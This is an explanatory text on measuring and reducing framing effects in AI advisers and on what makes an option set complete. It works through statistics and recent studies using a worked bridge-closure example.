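A framing test should include at least one change that ought to alter the decision, because otherwise a finding of no effect may only mean that the test can't detect one. Yang and colleagues checked that their method could detect an effect by swapping the patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes a similar check, in which the flip rate was below 9% for paraphrases and rose sharply when the patient's stated preferences were reversed.

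Yang and colleagues also found a real gender bias in a different dataset. They had models classify the subjects of 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses, then swapped the gender in each biography. In the larger of two models, the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But a regression estimating the average shift and its direction showed that making the subject female cut the odds of "professor" by about 38%. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size didn't change its answer.

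### An example with 400 bridges

Suppose a tester runs two advisers on the same 400 bridge cases. Reframing changes 60 recommendations from each adviser. Paraphrase changes 52 of adviser A's recommendations and 16 of adviser B's. The excess is the reframing flip rate *r* minus the paraphrase flip rate *p*. If we treat the two rates as independent, a rough 95% interval is:

(*r* − *p*) ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/400 + *p*(1 − *p*)/400)

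| | Reframing | Paraphrase | Excess | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 60 (15%) | 52 (13%) | 2 points | −2.8 to 6.8 points |
| Adviser B | 60 (15%) | 16 (4%) | 11 points | 7.0 to 15.0 points |

Adviser B is sensitive to framing, since reframing changes more of its recommendations than a comparable rewording does, probably by between 7 and 15 percentage points. For adviser A, the interval for this difference includes zero, so the tester can't conclude that reframing has more effect than other rewording. The tester also can't call adviser A reliable, because 13% of its recommendations change after a harmless paraphrase.

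The rates aren't really independent, because they come from the same 400 bridges and a finely balanced case is likely to flip under either rewording. Suppose that 40 of adviser A's cases flip both times. Then *b* = 20 flip only under reframing and *c* = 12 flip only under paraphrase. The paired standard error is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/400) ÷ 400 = 1.4 points

The 95% interval narrows to between −0.8 and 4.8 points. A tester should therefore keep the result for each case, not just the totals.

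The direction of the flips also matters. Suppose 55 of adviser A's 60 reframing flips go from "open" to "close" and 5 go the other way, while the paraphrase flips split evenly, 26 each way. The excess flip rate is still 2 points, but reframing raises the share of closures by 12.5 points and paraphrase doesn't raise it. With *b* = 55 and *c* = 5, the same formula gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 16 points for the rise. Comparing flip rates alone would not reveal this clear framing effect.

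### Showing that wording makes little difference

Adviser A's first interval included zero, but a non-significant difference between reframing and paraphrase is not evidence of invariance. With 40 bridges and the same flip rates, the interval would run from −13 to 17 points, which also includes zero but is consistent with a very large effect. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, the easiest way to pass would be to test fewer cases. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no effect as one of the most widespread misreadings in science.

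An equivalence test can show that a wording effect is too small to matter, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. The tester first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is 5 points or more and the hypothesis that it is −5 points or lower. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the difference counts as negligible. An equivalent, simpler check is whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

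If the rates are treated as independent, adviser A's 90% interval runs from −2.0 to 6.0 points, which would meet a 10-point threshold but not a 5-point one. Missing the 5-point threshold makes the result inconclusive; it doesn't show that the adviser is sensitive to the frame. The paired calculation gives −0.3 to 4.3 points, which meets the 5-point threshold. Without pairing, the tester would need more bridges. A formula from Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, implies about 775 cases for an 80% chance of meeting the 5-point threshold if both true flip rates are 13%. Halving the threshold would quadruple that number.

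A statistically detectable difference can still be negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, sets a 10-point threshold for the difference between the two languages. Four models showed a detectable difference, but it was never more than 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

The tester has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because anyone who sees the interval first can choose a threshold just wide enough to contain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore uses limits derived from the data only to state which effects the data rule out, not to prove equivalence. Chandramouli and Gernand set a 10-point threshold in a written plan after their first 360 runs and before the remaining 11,160. They also used 95% intervals, which makes the test stricter. Of their 24 combinations of model and condition, 2 met the 10-point threshold.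 None would have met a 5-point threshold, and 6 would have met a 15-point threshold.

Tomek and colleagues advise basing the threshold on the consequences of acting on the result. For an agency with 400 bridges, 5 points means up to 20 recommendations, so the agency must decide whether it could accept that many extra changes caused by the frame. It should also limit the difference in choice shares, since flips in one direction could close bridges across the whole network. The excess leaves out changes that paraphrasing also causes, so the agency needs a separate limit on the raw flip rate. Adviser A could meet the 5-point threshold for the excess even if 15% of its recommendations changed with the wording.

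## What framing tests have found in AI models and what reduces the effect

Wording a choice in terms of gains or losses changes many AI models' decisions, but the measured effect ranges from almost nothing to a near-complete reversal of preference. Much of that range arises because the tests differ in what the rewording changes, which answers the model may give, and whether the stated facts make one answer best. The most reliable remedy so far is to remove the difference in wording before the model decides. Telling a model to ignore the wording has had mixed results.

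### Gambles with stated payoffs

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States three choices between two gambles. One choice was between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version kept the same odds and amounts but changed the gains to losses. Each model had to answer A or B, ten times under each condition.

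The models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. For the conversational models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. Pairs of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning models.

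Ge and colleagues also report that gain-loss framing strongly affected the conversational models and hardly affected the reasoning models. However, their two versions are not an equivalent pair. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so a sound chooser should respond to the change. The study's measure of framing allows for this:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

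Here *p*(gain) is the share of runs that choose a given option when the amounts are winnings, and *p*(loss) is the share that choose the same option when the amounts are losses. Applying the formula to the choice between 5,000 and 3,500 shows what it rewards:

| Chooser | With winnings | With losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher expected payoff | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
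| Avoids risk with gains, seeks it with losses | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |

Someone who avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as many of the students in the disease problem did, gets a perfect score. This may explain why people seemed much less sensitive to framing than conversational models, which surprised the researchers. A model that always picked the first option would score 0 if both versions listed the options in the same order, and the order did strongly influence the conversational models. The study is therefore good evidence that reasoning models follow expected payoffs for both gains and losses, but it doesn't show how they respond to two descriptions of the same gamble.

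### Advice with an "uncertain" answer

Zhang and colleagues described the same probability in two ways but left out the payoffs. In one prompt, someone is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The model could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

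When the answer changed between gain and loss wording, the advice under loss wording was nearly always more cautious. Of the 2,153 changes counted in the overall rate of 32.4%, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

The rate was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 63.3%. It was 33.4% for GPT-5, 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.2% for GPT-4.1-mini, 23.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B. Three annotators who didn't know which wording the model had read rated its answers as conveying more risk after loss wording (3.51 out of 5) than after gain wording (3.24).

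None of these answers is clearly wrong, because the prompt omits how much success would return. Suppose failure loses the whole $8,000. If success returns $24,000, the expected return is 0.6 × $24,000 = $14,400, well above the stake. If success returns $10,000, the expected return is only $6,000, which is below the stake. The prompt fits both cases, so "uncertain" is a reasonable answer under either wording.

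The prompts are also written in the first person, so a user who mentions the chance of failure may be expressing worry, as the city official may have been when reporting the bridge's chance of failing. Some of the added caution could be a sensible response to that hint.

### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro gets different results

Gemini 2.5 Pro is among the models that Ge and colleagues found largely insensitive to framing, but it changed its answer in nearly a third of the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues. These results are compatible because the two teams gave the model different tasks.

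The gambles included payoffs and probabilities, so a model that calculates expected payoffs has a definite answer each time. The advice prompts had no such numbers. When the facts don't settle an answer, small influences such as wording can affect it more.

The "uncertain" answer probably matters too. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.21% of comparisons, so nearly all its changes were into or out of "uncertain". A model that had to pick A or B could become less sure without changing its choice. A change in advice from "uncertain" to "close the bridge" still matters to the city, so leaving out the middle answer would hide a real effect.

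The two studies also define framing differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro could score well on the gambles by changing its choice when winnings became losses, but any change counted against it in the advice study.

This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither team tested it. A direct test would give Gemini 2.5 Pro equivalent pairs with stated payoffs and offer the "uncertain" answer in half of the runs. The size of the model's framing effect also depends on the prompts. In a smaller set of 32 scenarios written in a conversational style, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer in 14.1% of comparisons.

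### Choosing between a safe option and a gamble

Chandramouli and Gernand gave models equivalent descriptions of the same options and required them to choose one. Their scenarios resemble the disease problem, with 600 people, 600 hectares, 600 pieces of equipment or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, with Gemini's thinking step turned off.

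All six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, choosing the safe option in 84% of runs under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. In the scenarios with an exact probability, the two options have the same expected value, since both keep 200 of the 600 on average.

Loss wording made these models take more risks, but it made models in the advice study more cautious, probably because it described different options. "400 people will die for certain" makes the safe option sound bad, so models shift toward the gamble. A 40% chance that an investment will not pay off makes the risky action sound bad, so models shift away from it. A tester therefore can't assume that loss wording always shifts advice in the same direction. For the bridge, "a 2 in 100 chance of failing" describes the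 risky option of keeping it open, so the advice study is the closer match.

Paraphrasing the scenarios without changing the frame also shifted the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A gap measured with a single wording is therefore a poor estimate of how framing affects a model in general.

Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive. But Ge and colleagues did not use equivalent pairs, so it is still unknown how reasoning models would do on these scenarios.

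### Forced choices in ten fields

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on decisions in ten fields, including lending, hiring, sentencing and investment. Its test, ICE-Guard, changes one detail of a case that should not affect the decision, such as a name, the prestige of a source or the wording of a statistic. A framing change might turn "95% of patients survived" into "5% of patients died". The model then chooses from a fixed list of decisions.

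Framing changes flipped 5.0% of decisions on average. To estimate noise, the researchers also ran 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of those flipped too. The overall average is therefore no evidence of a framing effect. The control edits were also very small, and paraphrases that changed as much text as the framing did would probably have flipped more decisions.

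In finance, framing flipped 20.4% of investment recommendations (95% interval 13.9% to 28.9%), compared with an average of 3.3% in the other nine fields. The true uncertainty may be wider than that interval. Each model saw only ten framing pairs per field, and if they all saw the same ten, the finance result depends on the details of ten investment cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped in 8 of its 100 framing cases. The 95% interval for that rate is roughly 4% to 15%, so the result could be noise. The rate is far below the model's 32.6% in the advice study, as expected if the "uncertain" answer accounts for much of the difference, but the two studies used different cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

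Invented cases may also understate framing effects. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 50 framing pairs from real criminal records in a dataset on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 16% of these pairs (interval 8.3% to 28.5%), compared with a rate of 1.8% across all 11 models on the invented sentencing cases. But the versions of the real cases stressed either reoffending or rehabilitation, which may have suggested different things about the defendant.

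These four studies tested several models that were recent in early 2026. In ICE-Guard, Claude Opus 4.6 flipped in 2% of its framing cases and GPT-5.2 in 3%, both below the noise estimate. In the advice study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never switched directly between "yes" and "no", though it changed category in more than a fifth of comparisons. None of the four studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, a later model that Chandramouli and Gernand used only to write paraphrases. An organisation that uses a model newer than those tested will need to run its own test.

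### Retellings that favour the rejected option

Some tests change much more than a statistic. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recorded which of two options a model chose in moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. A language model then rewrote each case to favour the option the first model had rejected. The rewrite could stress different values, contrast short-term with long-term consequences, or describe the rejected option more vividly.

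They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured a paraphrase baseline for each. The ranges below cover the three models:

| Rewriting | Flip rate with framing | Flip rate with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses different values | 36.3–47.2% | 18.0–21.5% |
| Contrasts short and long term | 23.0–37.9% | 15.9–23.3% |
| Makes one option more vivid | 8.6–17.4% | 11.3–18.5% |

Stressing different values flipped decisions roughly twice as often as paraphrasing did. Vivid description flipped up to 17.4% of decisions, but this was no more than paraphrasing did.

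A framing test needs equivalent descriptions, and the value-based rewritings are not equivalent. One example describes the same social media post as unsafe for people in one version and as a contested idea that opens a debate in another. A reasonable reader would expect two different posts. The high flip rates show that slanted descriptions can often change a small model's decision, but they overstate how sensitive the model is to neutral rewording.

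### Putting probabilities in one standard form

In the advice study, restating every probability in the same way reduced the framing effect the most. Whether the user mentioned a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the model received the same sentence, which gave both figures. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 32 conversational scenarios. The share of comparisons in which the answer changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

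The remaining 6.7% is about the same as the 7.1% disagreement between repeated runs of a single wording. This is expected because the gain and loss versions become the same prompt once both probabilities are in a standard sentence. The system removes the difference before the model can respond to it, without making the model itself less sensitive to framing.

For the bridge, the standard sentence could be "The chance of standing is 98 in 100 and the chance of failing is 2 in 100." Both city officials would then get the same advice, apart from random variation. Kühberger removed the framing effect in people in a similar way, by fully describing the programme with the certain outcome.

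The remedy has two limits. First, the software has to recognise every probability and convert it correctly. This was easy in the study because the prompts had a fixed slot for the probability sentence, but a real user might write that the bridge "should be fine, barring a one-in-fifty disaster". Second, the standard sentence is itself a choice of wording, so it ensures that both officials get the same advice, but not necessarily good advice. The city could test whether the wording affects the recommendation by reversing the order of the two figures.

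### Extracting the facts and applying a fixed rule

A system can also use a fixed rule, instead of the model, to make the decision. Basu and Chakraborty had the model read each case and fill in a short form, which the rule then turned into a decision. Their lending rule gives 2 points for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt relative to income, and approves the loan if the total is at least 2. The rule uses only the form, so the original wording can affect the decision only by changing what the model writes there.

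They tried this with nine models. These results combine all three kinds of change, to names, to sources and to framing, so they don't measure framing alone:

| Model | Model decides | Form and fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
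| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The median reduction was 49%, but GPT-5.2 got worse. The researchers think it probably filled in the form inconsistently. Under the lending rule, a small change in the model's judgement can reverse the decision. An applicant with fair credit, stable employment and high debt gets 1 point, so the rule rejects the loan. If a more favourable description leads the model to write "good" instead of "fair", the applicant gets 3 points and the rule approves the loan.

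This risk is greatest when the form asks for an opinion. In education, framing flipped none of the decisions when models answered freely but 16.3% when they filled in the form, which asked about matters such as how well an applicant suited the programme. In finance, the framing flip rate fell from 20.4% to 10.0%, which is still substantial. In hiring, framing flipped no decisions when models used the form and rule.

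The researchers then corrected the extraction prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 after seeing where wording had influenced the form. They report that the form, the rule and the correction together reduced flips by 78%. But the correction itself reduced them only from 5 to 4 in 300 cases, which is too small a change to show that it helped.

A city could use this remedy for the bridge if its form recorded measured quantities, such as the chance of collapse and the extra minutes an ambulance would take. The wording could still influence the decision through a field that rated the bridge's condition as "good", "fair" or "poor".

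### Giving the model more information

Chandramouli and Gernand tested whether framing matters less when a model can read more about the options. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards, which covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who would be affected. The table gives the difference in safe choices between gain and loss wording, in percentage points:

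| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The gap was smaller with cards in 17 of the 18 combinations. Only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two cards met the researchers' 10-point threshold. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

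The information on the cards may not have caused the improvement. Most of the facts counted against the gamble, and models gambled most under loss wording, so the cards could have moved them to the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording. The prompt format also changed when cards became available. The benefits card described what would be kept and the worst-case card described what would be lost, so a model that opened both saw the outcomes worded both ways. A fairer test would use cards that favour neither option.

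For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Excluding that scenario, their gaps were at most 3 points. The models may have learned the usual response to the disease problem from their training data, or the mention of deaths may itself have had an effect. The researchers did not test either explanation.

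A similar comparison with 198 students is also inconclusive, because the students decided how many cards to open and each topic appeared in only one wording. Those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often in the loss scenarios, while those who opened more showed no clear difference.

### Instructing the model or changing its internal state

Telling models to ignore the wording is simpler than using the standard sentence, but it helped much less. When Zhang and colleagues told models to work out the chances of both success and failure, and then to base their advice on the probabilities and facts, changes of answer fell from 34.2% to 22.8%.

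Hwang and colleagues found that a general instruction to be objective raised flip rates from 28.6% to 50.7% for Llama, from 21.9% to 52.3% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 53.1% for Qwen. Asking for written reasoning before the decision also raised them. With two options, choosing each answer by coin toss would produce a flip rate near 50%, so the instruction may have made the answers more erratic in general rather than more sensitive to framing. Running the paraphrase baseline with the same instruction would help show which of these happened.

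They then tried changing the model's hidden state, the set of numbers it computes internally as it reads the text. Their method, VALIGN, has three steps:

1. Ask the model what values guide its decisions, and record the direction in the hidden state that corresponds to its answer.
2. Compare the hidden states for framed and unframed versions of many cases, and find the four directions in which wording about time and vividness shifts them most.
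3. For each new case, tell the model to rely on its core values, add the values direction to the hidden state, and remove the part that lies along the four framing directions.

If **h** is the hidden state after adding the values direction and **v**₁ to **v**₄ are the framing directions, each of length 1, the removal step is:

**h**′ = **h** − Σᵢ (**h** · **v**ᵢ) **v**ᵢ

VALIGN reduced the overall flip rate to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. Without the removal step, Llama's flip rate for wording about time was 45.6%, higher than the unmodified model's 30.2%.

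Llama's new overall rate is below its original paraphrase baselines of 18% to 24%, so VALIGN may make decisions more stable under any rewording. A tester would still need to check that the model responds to changes that should affect its decisions. The method also requires access to the model's hidden state, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### Training models to apply stated costs

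Yamin and colleagues trained six small models to follow the decision rule itself. Three were from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen3.5, and the largest had 12 billion parameters. Each model first estimated the probability of an event five times from the evidence alone. The training examples then paired the model's average estimate with the action that has the lower expected cost at that probability.

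The researchers expressed each pair of costs in eight ways. For example, the college's decision about student support could appear as paying for an intervention, buying insurance, placing a bet or trading a contract. The wording and the named actions changed, but the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile stayed the same. They left two of the eight versions out of each round of training, and kept 5 of the 20 subject areas for testing, to see whether the models had learned the rule or only memorised formats.

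Training made the models substantially more coherent, and in many situations the improvement carried over to subject areas and versions they had not seen. The researchers measured how much a model's probability estimate moves once costs appear and how often its action contradicts the estimate it gives. If the estimate never moves and the action always follows from it, the decision must be the same in all eight versions, because the threshold is the same. Near the threshold, even a small movement can reverse the decision. For example, when support is worthwhile above 9.1%, a shift from 10% to 8% reverses it.

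Coherent estimates can still be inaccurate. Since the training preserves the model's own probabilities, a model that badly underestimates the risk of dropping out will withhold support however the question is worded.

The team also trained models to recognise when a decision can't be made. They replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the college example, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a remark that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The correct response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Models learned to do this, but became worse at deciding when all the costs were present. The researchers therefore used two models, one to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. This arrangement had the best overall accuracy for five of the six models.

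This kind of training might also reduce the changes that Zhang and colleagues found, although neither study tested this. Their startup prompt gives a probability but no payoffs. A model that had learned to look for missing costs should ask what success would be worth, whether the user mentions a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure.

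## What it means for an option set to be complete

An adviser that gives the same advice however a question is worded can still give bad advice if its list leaves out the best option, such as a weight limit on the bridge. The completeness test checks for missing options, and its result depends on what "complete" means.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A list is logically exhaustive if the city can't avoid doing one of the things on it. Adding "or anything else" makes any list exhaustive, but that doesn't help, because an adviser can't estimate the cost of "anything else" without knowing what it is.

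A list covers the feasible set if it names everything the city could do. A chess player can make such a list because the rules fix the legal moves in every position, but it isn't practical for the bridge. The city could set the weight limit at any number of tonnes and apply it at any hours, and ten separate yes-or-no measures, such as a speed limit or a closed lane, would combine into 1,024 plans.

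A list is good enough for the decision if no missing option is much better than the best one listed. This is the meaning a tester needs. Let F be the feasible set, A the option set, and V(x) the value of option x given what the city knows now:

loss from omission = max V(x) over F − max V(x) over A

Suppose a collapse would cost the city $200 million. The value of each option is minus its total expected cost:

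| Option | Chance of collapse | Expected cost of collapse | Cost of detours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep open | 2% | $4.0m | $0 | $4.0m |
| Close | 0% | $0 | $5.0m | $5.0m |
| Weight limit | 0.5% | $1.0m | $1.2m | $2.2m |

If these are the only feasible options, leaving out the weight limit costs the city $1.8 million, the difference between $4.0 million and $2.2 million. Suppose a slightly lower limit would reduce the total to $2.1 million. A list with the original limit would still omit countless other possible limits, but the city would lose only $0.1 million by using it. The number of missing options is therefore a poor guide to how much their absence matters.

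If the adviser also chooses badly from its list, the two losses add up:

V(best feasible) − V(chosen) = loss from omission + [V(best listed) − V(chosen)]

An adviser that recommends closure costs the city $2.8 million more than the original weight limit would. Of that, $1.8 million comes from leaving the weight limit off the list and $1.0 million from picking the worse of the two listed options. An evaluation that scores choices against the rest of the list would count only the $1.0 million.

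### Options that a two-way question hides

"Should we close the bridge or keep it open?" makes four kinds of option easy to overlook:

- Wait. The city could leave the bridge open for a month and then decide again. It would run about a twelfth of the year's risk, which is worthwhile if something due that month could change the decision.
- Gather information. It could inspect the bridge before choosing.
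- Do part of it. It could impose the weight limit, or close one lane.
- Hand over the decision. It could refer the case to the regional bridge engineers. The value of doing so depends on how well they would choose and how long they would take.

Inspecting the bridge first can be better than any of the options in the table. Suppose the 2% risk arises because the bridge has a 10% chance of hidden damage and a damaged bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing, while an undamaged bridge is safe. A quick inspection costs $0.1 million and would reveal any damage. The city would then close the bridge only if it was damaged, at an expected total cost of 0.1 + 0.1 × 5.0 = $0.6 million. With inspection in the feasible set, the loss from considering only "close" and "keep open" rises from $1.8 million to $3.4 million.

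In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl could ruin the omelette, and throwing it away could waste a good egg. The cook can also break it into a saucer and look, which only means washing a saucer.

### Two other uses of the word

Preferences are complete when the decision-maker can compare any two options. This is independent of whether the list of options is complete. An adviser could rank closing a bridge against keeping it open but never think of a weight limit, or it could list every sensible plan but be unable to rank them.

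In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) use "menu completeness" in a different sense. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios by replying "A" or "B", and measured the probability that the reply was one of those letters. Most models scored above 0.96, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.758. A high score shows that a model keeps to the offered list, which can be the opposite of what a completeness test is meant to detect. For example, an adviser that rejected both options and suggested a weight limit would score lower even if that was better advice.

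### Why inspecting the list can't show that it is complete

Two cities could have identical bridges and list the same two options, closing the bridge at $5.0 million or keeping it open at $4.0 million. In the first city, a weight limit is also feasible, and the loss from omitting it is $1.8 million. The second city has no other feasible options, so its loss from omission is zero. Any check that uses only the list and its values will give both cities the same result, so it will be wrong about one of them.

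An adviser can draw on what it knows about other bridges, but then it is comparing the list with a longer list of its own, which may also have gaps. A limit on how good any option could be is more helpful. If the best option on the list costs $50,000 and no plan can cost less than nothing, the loss from omission can't be more than $50,000, whatever options are missing.

Savage's theory traces the gaps to what he called small worlds, simplified descriptions of a decision that ignore distinctions a full description would include. For example, a report that says only whether the bridge will "stand" or "fail" doesn't distinguish failure under a heavy lorry from failure in a flood. A weight limit would help prevent only the first, so nobody could work out from that report what the limit would achieve. Savage thought that people have to use small worlds because the alternative is to plan a whole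 life as one decision. He admitted that he could give no general rule for choosing them, and left the choice to judgement and experience.

Later work on unawareness deals with possibilities that a decision-maker has never considered. Someone who has never thought of a bridge flooding can't give it a probability, as someone who is merely uncertain about it could. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) proposes that when a new possibility turns up, the decision-maker should give it some probability and keep the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Suppose engineers think that any collapse of a bridge would come from overloading (75%) or corrosion (25%). They then learn about scour, in which a river washes away the ground around a bridge's foundations, and give it 20%. The rule leaves 60% for overloading and 20% for corrosion, which keeps their ratio at three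 to one.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this rule doesn't hold in general, because the new possibility may be evidence about the old ones. If the engineers suspected overloading only because of cracks that scour would explain equally well, most of the probability assigned to scour should come from overloading. Discovering a possibility can therefore change the existing comparison. It can also reveal options that made no sense before, such as piling rock around the foundations.

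A decision-maker can suspect that an option is missing without knowing what it is. A city that has often found a better plan too late has good reason to distrust its current list and search further, for example by asking people who haven't seen the list. But the suspicion alone doesn't give the city another option to compare with closure.

### Whether models notice that the right answer is missing

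Exam questions are an easier version of the problem, because a solver can work out the answer and see that it isn't listed. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told models to abstain if no listed option was valid, and set scores of +4 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

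| Model | Correct when the answer was listed | Picked a wrong option after its removal | The same, on questions it had always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column matters most because it leaves out questions that the model couldn't reliably solve in the first place. Some of these choices might still have been reasonable guesses. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score if an option has more than a 20% chance of being right, by the model's own estimate. But raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points, which lifts that threshold from 11% to 33%, hardly changed the results for the six models Kim and Jung tested this way. Telling models that the list might contain no valid option had a much larger effect. For Gemini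 3.0 Flash, the rate in the last column was 31.2% when the prompt gave only the scoring rule.

A missing answer is harder to detect when the remaining options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested decision models, which return a probability for each listed option, on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct choice. The models picked it 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset. When the other choices were the example's own wrong choices, the models picked it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and 7% to 37% of the time on European Court of Human Rights cases. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models that answer questions about videos stayed nearly as confident in their choice after the correct answer was removed.

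A missing option in a decision is even harder to detect. Unlike a false sum, keeping the bridge open is a mistake only because a weight limit would be better, and an adviser can't see that without thinking of the limit.

### How long to keep looking

Since no list of real plans is ever provably complete, a sensible aim is to search until further searching costs more than it is likely to gain:

keep looking while the expected value of max(V(new) − V(best so far), 0) > cost of the next search

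Suppose the city has only its original two options, and a $50,000 study has a 10% chance of finding one that saves $1.8 million. The expected gain is $180,000, so the study is worth doing. Once the city has found the weight limit and the inspection, another study might have a 2% chance of saving a further $0.5 million. The expected gain is then $10,000, which is less than the study would cost, so the city should stop looking.

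The weak point is the 10%, which is an estimate about options that nobody has described, and improving it costs money too. The economist Herbert Simon had proposed a less demanding rule in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which is to take the first option that meets a set standard, called an aspiration level. He later named this satisficing. It needs no probabilities, but the result depends heavily on the standard. If the city accepts any plan costing under $4.5 million, it will keep the bridge open and never discover the weight limit, but if it insists on $3 million, it will reject both listed options and have to look further. Simon suggested that the standard should rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

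The tradeoff is different for an AI adviser because a language model can very easily suggest twenty more plans. The main drawbacks of adding options are then the work of evaluating them and any harm the longer list does to the choice.

### When a new option changes the ranking of the old ones

Adding an option can give the adviser something better to pick, but it can also change the adviser's preference between two options that were already there. This second effect is called menu dependence, and it violates the principle of independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its simplest form, the principle means that an adviser that prefers closing the bridge to keeping it open should not reverse that preference because a third option was added.

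People break this rule in predictable ways. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues reported in 1982. Adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one of two options, but not clearly worse than the other, can reverse the choice between them. For the bridge, the decoy could be a two-year closure for the same repairs that a one-year closure would complete. It is clearly worse than the one-year closure, but still safer than keeping the bridge open. Adding it can make the one-year closure look more attractive, although that option has not changed.

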